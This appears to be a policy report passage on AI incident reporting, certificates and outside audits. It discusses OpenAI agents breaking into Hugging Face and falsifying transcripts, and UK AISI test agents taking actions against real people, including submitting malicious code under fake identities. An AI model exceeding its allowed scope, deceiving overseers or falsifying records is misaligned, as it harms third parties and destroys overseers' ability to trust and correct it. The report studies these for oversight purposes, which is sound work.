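On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the internal service, about a flaw. On 20 July, it told Hugging Face about the OpenAI agents. OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement on 28 and 29 July, adding that the agents had used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the same time, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's technical report and METR's report came out on 26 August.

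SB 53 did not require anyone to publish any of this. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The break-in caused no known injuries, so the only reporting category likely to apply was a model deceiving its developer. Sixteen days later, METR published evidence that agents had falsified their transcripts. This strengthens the case for a report, although California would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

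The EU code fits better, because it lists cyberattacks and OpenAI has signed it. But the AI Act generally exempts testing models before they go on the market, and the research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release. GPT-5.6 Sol was already a commercial product, so the five-day deadline arguably applied to its part in the attack. The code doesn't require companies to publish their reports, so outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

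The date a reporting period starts matters as much as its length. The next table shows when a report would have been due if each deadline had applied, counting from 5 July, when OpenAI found the compromise of its own service, and from 20 July, when it connected its agents to Hugging Face.

| Deadline | Counted from 5 July | Counted from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE, 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July |
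| EU code, 5 days | 10 July | 25 July |
| SB 53, 15 days | 20 July | 4 August |

The agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. A report due on 8 or 10 July could have warned a regulator before then, but the 5 July compromise affected only OpenAI's own systems and probably met none of the definitions. A duty to report near misses would have helped more here than a shorter deadline for completed attacks.

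OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Voluntary disclosure has already left the public unaware of at least one incident. In May, OpenAI's agents took over a German website, according to a Reuters report mentioned by Mission Local.

#### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices. As the Associated Press describes it, the case rests on public nuisance and deceptive statements, not on a missing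 SB 53 report.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's table of early warnings partly supports that allegation, but it doesn't establish what the company's leaders knew or whether they broke the law. Bonta also called the break-in one of "80 known incidents" (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

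The lawsuit also shows that a company's disclosures can be used against it, since some of OpenAI's own publications appear as evidence. Companies may publish less about future incidents if the law lets them choose. But fifteen Republican attorneys general had already demanded that OpenAI preserve its evidence, as Park reported for the news site Forkast, so keeping quiet would not have kept the records out of court.

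### The Mythos 5 test

The UK AI Security Institute detected the incident itself on 28 July, according to its *Incident Report*, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring because the institute had no live monitoring of the test.

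The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations:

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

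The 21% rate (nine of 43 runs) isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

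The institute searched the transcripts of all 122 runs with software and by hand. It then scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The wider search makes its account more useful than one limited to a single incident, because it can show whether the institute had missed earlier cases.

The institute published on 4 August, a week after the alert. Before publishing, it informed GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had contacted. The institute also planned an independent review by METR.

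The law probably didn't require anyone to report the incident. The rules in California and the EU apply to developers, so they don't cover the institute, which is a government tester. Anthropic is a developer, but the agent deceived strangers rather than Anthropic, and nobody was hurt. The EU code might cover a successful cyberattack of this kind, but a maintainer stopped this one.

The institute's August report did not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its intended scope. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also exceeded that scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

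Anthropic said it planned its own alignment assessment of the institute's transcripts. It was responding to the institute's findings, whereas OpenAI was investigating itself for most of the Hugging Face incident.

### What a common form would have required

In February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 criteria cover what happened, when and where, who was affected, the type and severity of harm, and the evidence. They also cover the system, its task and data, the organisations behind it, and the industry that used it. Only some criteria are mandatory, and countries can add their own. The framework isn't law, so a developer has to follow it only if a regulator adopts it.

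The OECD defines an *incident* as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and a *hazard* as one that could plausibly lead to harm. The Hugging Face break-in was an incident. The compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July was at least a hazard for outsiders, and so was the malicious code that the maintainer refused. A form based on these definitions would have included a category for both near misses.

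The table below applies the OECD criteria and the legal reporting requirements to the two cases.

| Fact | Who asks for it | Hugging Face break-in | Mythos 5 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | OECD, EU code, both states | 11 to 13 July for the intrusion; earlier for the preparations | 25 to 28 July |
| Model | OECD, EU code | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
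| Harm | OECD, EU code | Agents took credentials, code and some private data | None found |
| Internal use by the developer | Both states | Yes | No |
| Cause | EU code | Cheating, persistence on impossible tasks, agents adopting each other's goals | A hard task, faulty instructions in some runs, open internet access |
| State of the safeguards | None directly | Reduced | Cyber safeguards off |
| Earlier warnings | None directly | Late May, 27 June and 5 July | Institute searched older transcripts |

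Incident reports need to define clearly what period they cover. For the attack by a rogue OpenAI agent, KQED describes more than 17,000 automated actions in "a matter of hours", while eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* gives roughly 17,600 over five days. OpenAI puts the production compromise at three days. These figures could all be accurate if they measure different parts of the attack, but a database that combined them would be misleading.

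A field for whether the model was on sale would also help, because readers need to know this to assess the risk to ordinary customers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* refers to an experimental model that OpenAI "released" in July, although OpenAI describes the main model as an internal prototype.

None of the forms would have replaced an investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether training had rewarded the behaviour. A developer can answer the first question within days, but the last may take months.

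#### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures differ

OpenAI published more about its own mistakes than Anthropic did, including a timeline with the alert that staff decided not to act on. Anthropic had less to disclose about the Mythos 5 test because the institute ran it and held the logs. A fairer comparison is with three other incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to a configuration error in an outside company's test environment that connected the models to the internet.

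For those three incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees could also share confidential information. On paper, these terms are much better than the six days and fixed dates METR had at OpenAI, and they make it easier to tell whether an incident was part of a pattern. But OpenAI acted faster, and METR was on site ten days after the 19 July alert.

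#### Incident databases

Public databases cover incidents involving many companies, but they rely mostly on published accounts. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and its editors group reports about the same event. Its entries typically give a description, the date, the alleged developer and deployer, the people harmed, and links to the reports. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds and sorts news articles automatically.

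These databases are useful for finding examples of a type of failure, such as agents that exceed their permissions, but the number of entries is a poor measure of how common the failure is because it depends on what journalists cover and companies disclose. The Hugging Face break-in produced hundreds of pages of published material, but the billing agent's wrong balance would almost certainly never appear in one of these databases, even if the same fault affected thousands of customers at other companies.

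Official reports could fill part of this gap. Under SB 53, members of the public can also report potential incidents (California Governor's Office, 2025), but California will publish only anonymised summaries. If a summary describes an agent that escaped a test, a researcher may not be able to tell whether the case is already in the databases. A shared incident number, which the developer could also put in its own report, would prevent double counting without revealing confidential details.

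## Certificates and outside audits

System cards, safety frameworks and most incident reports come from the companies they describe. Certificates and outside audits add an independent assessment, but they often cover less than customers expect. The billing company could earn a certificate for how it manages AI while its agent was still quoting €480 from an outdated invoice.

### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

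ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for certifying how a company manages AI. It applies to the company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI, together called its *AI management system*. According to NSF, a certifier, clauses 4 to 10 cover matters such as leadership, risk assessment and improvement, and Annex A lists controls for specific risks, such as bias or poor data.

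The company first sets the scope, which can be a single department, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. The billing company could include customer service but leave out the team that uses AI to chase late payments. The company then assesses its risks and selects the Annex A controls that address them. To meet a control on data quality, for example, it might check that the invoices in its cache are current.

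An outside certifier then audits the company in two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the documents to see whether the company is ready. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether staff follow the procedures. For example, the auditor might pick ten complaints about the billing agent and check whether someone investigated each one within the company's own deadline.

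Openlayer estimates that certification takes 6 to 12 months and that the first audit costs from $5,000 to more than $30,000. The certifier returns every year for a smaller check and normally repeats the full audit after three years. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate, or reduce its scope.

None of this measures how often the agent is right. AIQI Consortium says the standard focuses on an organisation's practices, while the EU AI Act focuses on the safety of individual systems. It also says a new company may be able to get certified before it is fully operational, so a certificate can exist before there is any AI performance to judge. Openlayer warns that the certificate alone doesn't satisfy the AI Act.

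Good procedures still help, because a company that investigates every complaint will probably find the fault in its invoice cache sooner than one that doesn't. But a customer who wants to know the agent's error rate needs test results.

### The certificates vendors hold

The next table compares ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The entries for Google and Amazon describe certificates they held in 2025, and their scope may have grown since.

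| Vendor | Scope | Date | Certifying body |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | See its trust portal | Listed by June 2026 | See its trust portal |
| Anthropic | The company's AI management system | January 2025 | Schellman |
| Google | Google Cloud AI services, including Vertex AI | Held in 2025 | Named on the certificate |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | 2025 | Named on the certificate |
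| Amazon | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | November 2024 | Schellman |
| IBM | Granite models | 2025 | Schellman |

A certificate's scope matters most to a customer. Microsoft describes a certificate for its office assistants, so a company that builds agents on Microsoft Foundry should look for one that names Foundry. Salesforce also certified particular products, which are Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI.

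Anthropic (2025) lists rigorous testing among the key elements of its certified system. This means an auditor looked at how Anthropic organises its testing, not that Claude passed a safety test set by the auditor. A prepared company can get certified quickly. IBM says its certification took under three months and that the auditors found no *nonconformities*, or failures to meet a requirement.

Vendors of observability tools often hold certificates for information security. In 2025, Langfuse advertised an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and an auditor's SOC 2 report. These help customers judge whether their traces are safe from theft, but not whether Langfuse's AI features work well.

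OpenAI's certificate shows how little customers can learn from a listing. StackPosture, which tracks companies' security credentials, confirmed on 10 June 2026 that OpenAI listed ISO/IEC 42001, but gave no scope or certifier. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that staff had decided not to stop after an earlier alert. The auditor may have done nothing wrong, because the certificate's scope may not have included internal cyber tests. But a customer couldn't have learned from the listing how OpenAI would handle such an alert.

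### AIUC-1 and the NIST framework

AIUC-1, a newer certification standard for agents, requires technical tests as well as an audit of procedures. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. According to the auditor Schellman, AIUC first helps the customer fix gaps in its policies and software. It then attacks the agent to look for problems such as prompt injection, leaked data, unsafe tool calls and invented facts. Finally, Schellman audits the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

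AIUC-1 requires new attack tests every quarter and a review of the controls every year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that contributes to the standard. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software for auditors, says its AIUC-1 certification involved thousands of attack scenarios. Fieldguide also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Holding both is sensible because the two standards cover different things.

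Suppose the billing agent withstands all 2,000 test attacks. Its true failure rate against similar attacks could still be about 0.15%, so an attacker who tried 1,000 times might succeed once or twice. The tests could also miss the €480 error, because the agent invented nothing and nobody attacked it. To find that error, someone would have to write a scenario with an outdated invoice in the cache. And if the company switched to a new model the day after a quarterly test, the agent could run on that model for almost three months before the next test.

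The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, offers guidance but no certificate. It organises the work into four functions: *govern* (assign responsibility), *map* (identify the system's uses and risks), *measure* (test and track the risks) and *manage* (decide what to do about them). The billing company could map the risk of outdated invoices, measure how often balances are wrong, and stop the agent from quoting balances if the error rate exceeded the company's own limit, since NIST doesn't set one.

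NIST is updating the framework, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says state lawmakers are using it as a baseline for binding rules. A vendor that claims to be "aligned with NIST" may have done careful work, but the claim doesn't mean anyone outside the company checked it.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
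| Subject | A company's management of AI | An agent and the controls around it | A company's handling of AI risks |
| Attacks on the system | No set tests | At least quarterly | Suggested where useful |
| Outside decision | Accredited certifier | Auditor such as Schellman | None |
| What a customer learns | The company follows its procedures within the scope | The agent met the standard when tested | The company says it uses the guidance |

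### Audits against a developer's safety framework

Customers who want to know whether a developer keeps its promises about catastrophic risks need a different audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines this kind of audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. It recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, including models used only inside the company. It also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, each providing more confidence in the findings than the one below, and recommends the lowest as a baseline for the industry.

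Parts of such an audit are straightforward. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, so an auditor can compare the dates. The auditor could also read the board's minutes to see whether it approved a policy change. An auditor would find it much harder to determine whether a model gives "significant help" to someone building a weapon.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between checking a developer's own assessment, which may include repeating its tests, and assessing the system with different methods. Repeating a weak test would confirm the result but not reveal what the test missed.

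As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full outside audit of whether a leading developer followed its own safety framework. METR has come closest, with reviews of developers' risk claims. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything. Its more recent work is more thorough, but still mostly assesses how large a risk is rather than whether a company kept its commitments.

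METR's access has varied. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with four developers, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

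| METR's work | Access, among other things | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 risk report | Internal documents, written answers, interviews | METR tried to mark conclusions that relied on non-public evidence |
| Anthropic's February 2026 report | Five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | METR again tried to mark such conclusions |
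| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | The most capable internal models, with their full reasoning | No important redactions except where noted |
| AI research at Anthropic, October 2026 | High access to non-public evidence | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October assessment is directly relevant to Anthropic's framework, which has a threshold for automated research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but redactions prevent readers from checking most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, particularly for a company trying to slow the race, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations.

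METR now has more regular access to Anthropic. In September, Amodei promised that embedded outside evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require redactions. The arrangement could produce the first real compliance audit if METR publishes findings on specific commitments.

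Until then, outsiders mostly check what they can see. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. A missing document is easy to spot from outside, but disagreements about what a promise means are harder to settle.

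One such disagreement concerned OpenAI's safeguards against misaligned models. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that OpenAI called its wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear. The article points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release. An auditor with that authority could have made OpenAI clarify the rule before the release.

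### When the company pays its own auditor

A company that hires its auditor can choose a lenient one, limit the questions and decline to renew the contract after a bad report. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) raises this concern about OpenAI and Anthropic. The concern also applies to certificates. For example, IBM praises its "long-term relationship" with Schellman, which it has used for several certifications. Such a relationship saves time, but it also gives Schellman a financial reason to keep IBM satisfied.

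AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, helps customers meet it and runs the tests. It is also linked to Anthropic, whose models run in agents, through an investment by Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Schellman's separate audit reduces the conflict, though Schellman relies partly on AIUC's test results.

AIUC's supporters reply that insurance changes its incentives. *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder and a Schellman auditor, argues that a tester whose results support an insurance policy has something to lose if the agent fails. That gives the tester a good reason to look for costly failures, but a €70 billing error may never lead to a claim, even if thousands of customers receive one.

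Not taking payment removes only some of the pressure. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free model access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and it shares a research centre with some of them. The paper also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The revocable authority seems the most serious problem, because a larger and more distant evaluator would have it too.

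Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It uses Accenture as an evaluator, although the two companies announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025. Accenture may earn too little of its revenue from Anthropic to count as dependent on it, but it still has a commercial reason to keep the relationship friendly.

#### Accreditation

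Accreditation means that another body checks the certifier. For example, the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for certifiers of AI management systems. The rules cover auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the time an audit must take, so a certifier can't easily win business by offering a one-day audit. Anthropic's and Amazon's first certificates predate these rules, although general rules for certifiers already applied. A company can still choose a narrow scope for its certificate when the certifier is accredited.

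No comparable system yet covers audits of safety frameworks, but California has started to build one. Transparency Coalition reports on two new laws there: SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a registry and bans unregistered companies from offering AI audits. Virginia is studying how to license auditors.

#### Disclosure rules

METR negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Otherwise, readers of the October assessment might have assumed that the published evidence was complete. A good disclosure rule would also require auditors to publish who paid them, which questions the company excluded and what access it refused. These disclosures would help readers recognise a weak audit, though they wouldn't improve it.

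#### Legal mandates

Voluntary promises leave the timing and scope to the companies. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. But no date is set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a developer could meet the deadline by signing a contract.

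Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, so they can't skip it after a bad year. It also sets rules on the auditor's access, how long to keep the results and what to publish. As in California, though, a developer can write itself an easier framework, unless the law sets standards for the framework or the auditor evaluates it.

Government bodies can avoid the payment problem by doing some of the checking themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, supports letting companies design their safety practices while the state verifies their claims. According to the report, California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate them. Finding experts with no ties to developers may be difficult. Two people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic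 and OpenAI, which the report discloses.

The EU has the strongest powers of this kind. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) warns that developers still partly define what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public list of these choices. Developers would have to disclose what they chose but would remain free to choose it. An auditor could then report that a company had followed its framework and also show where that framework was easier to meet than a competitor's.
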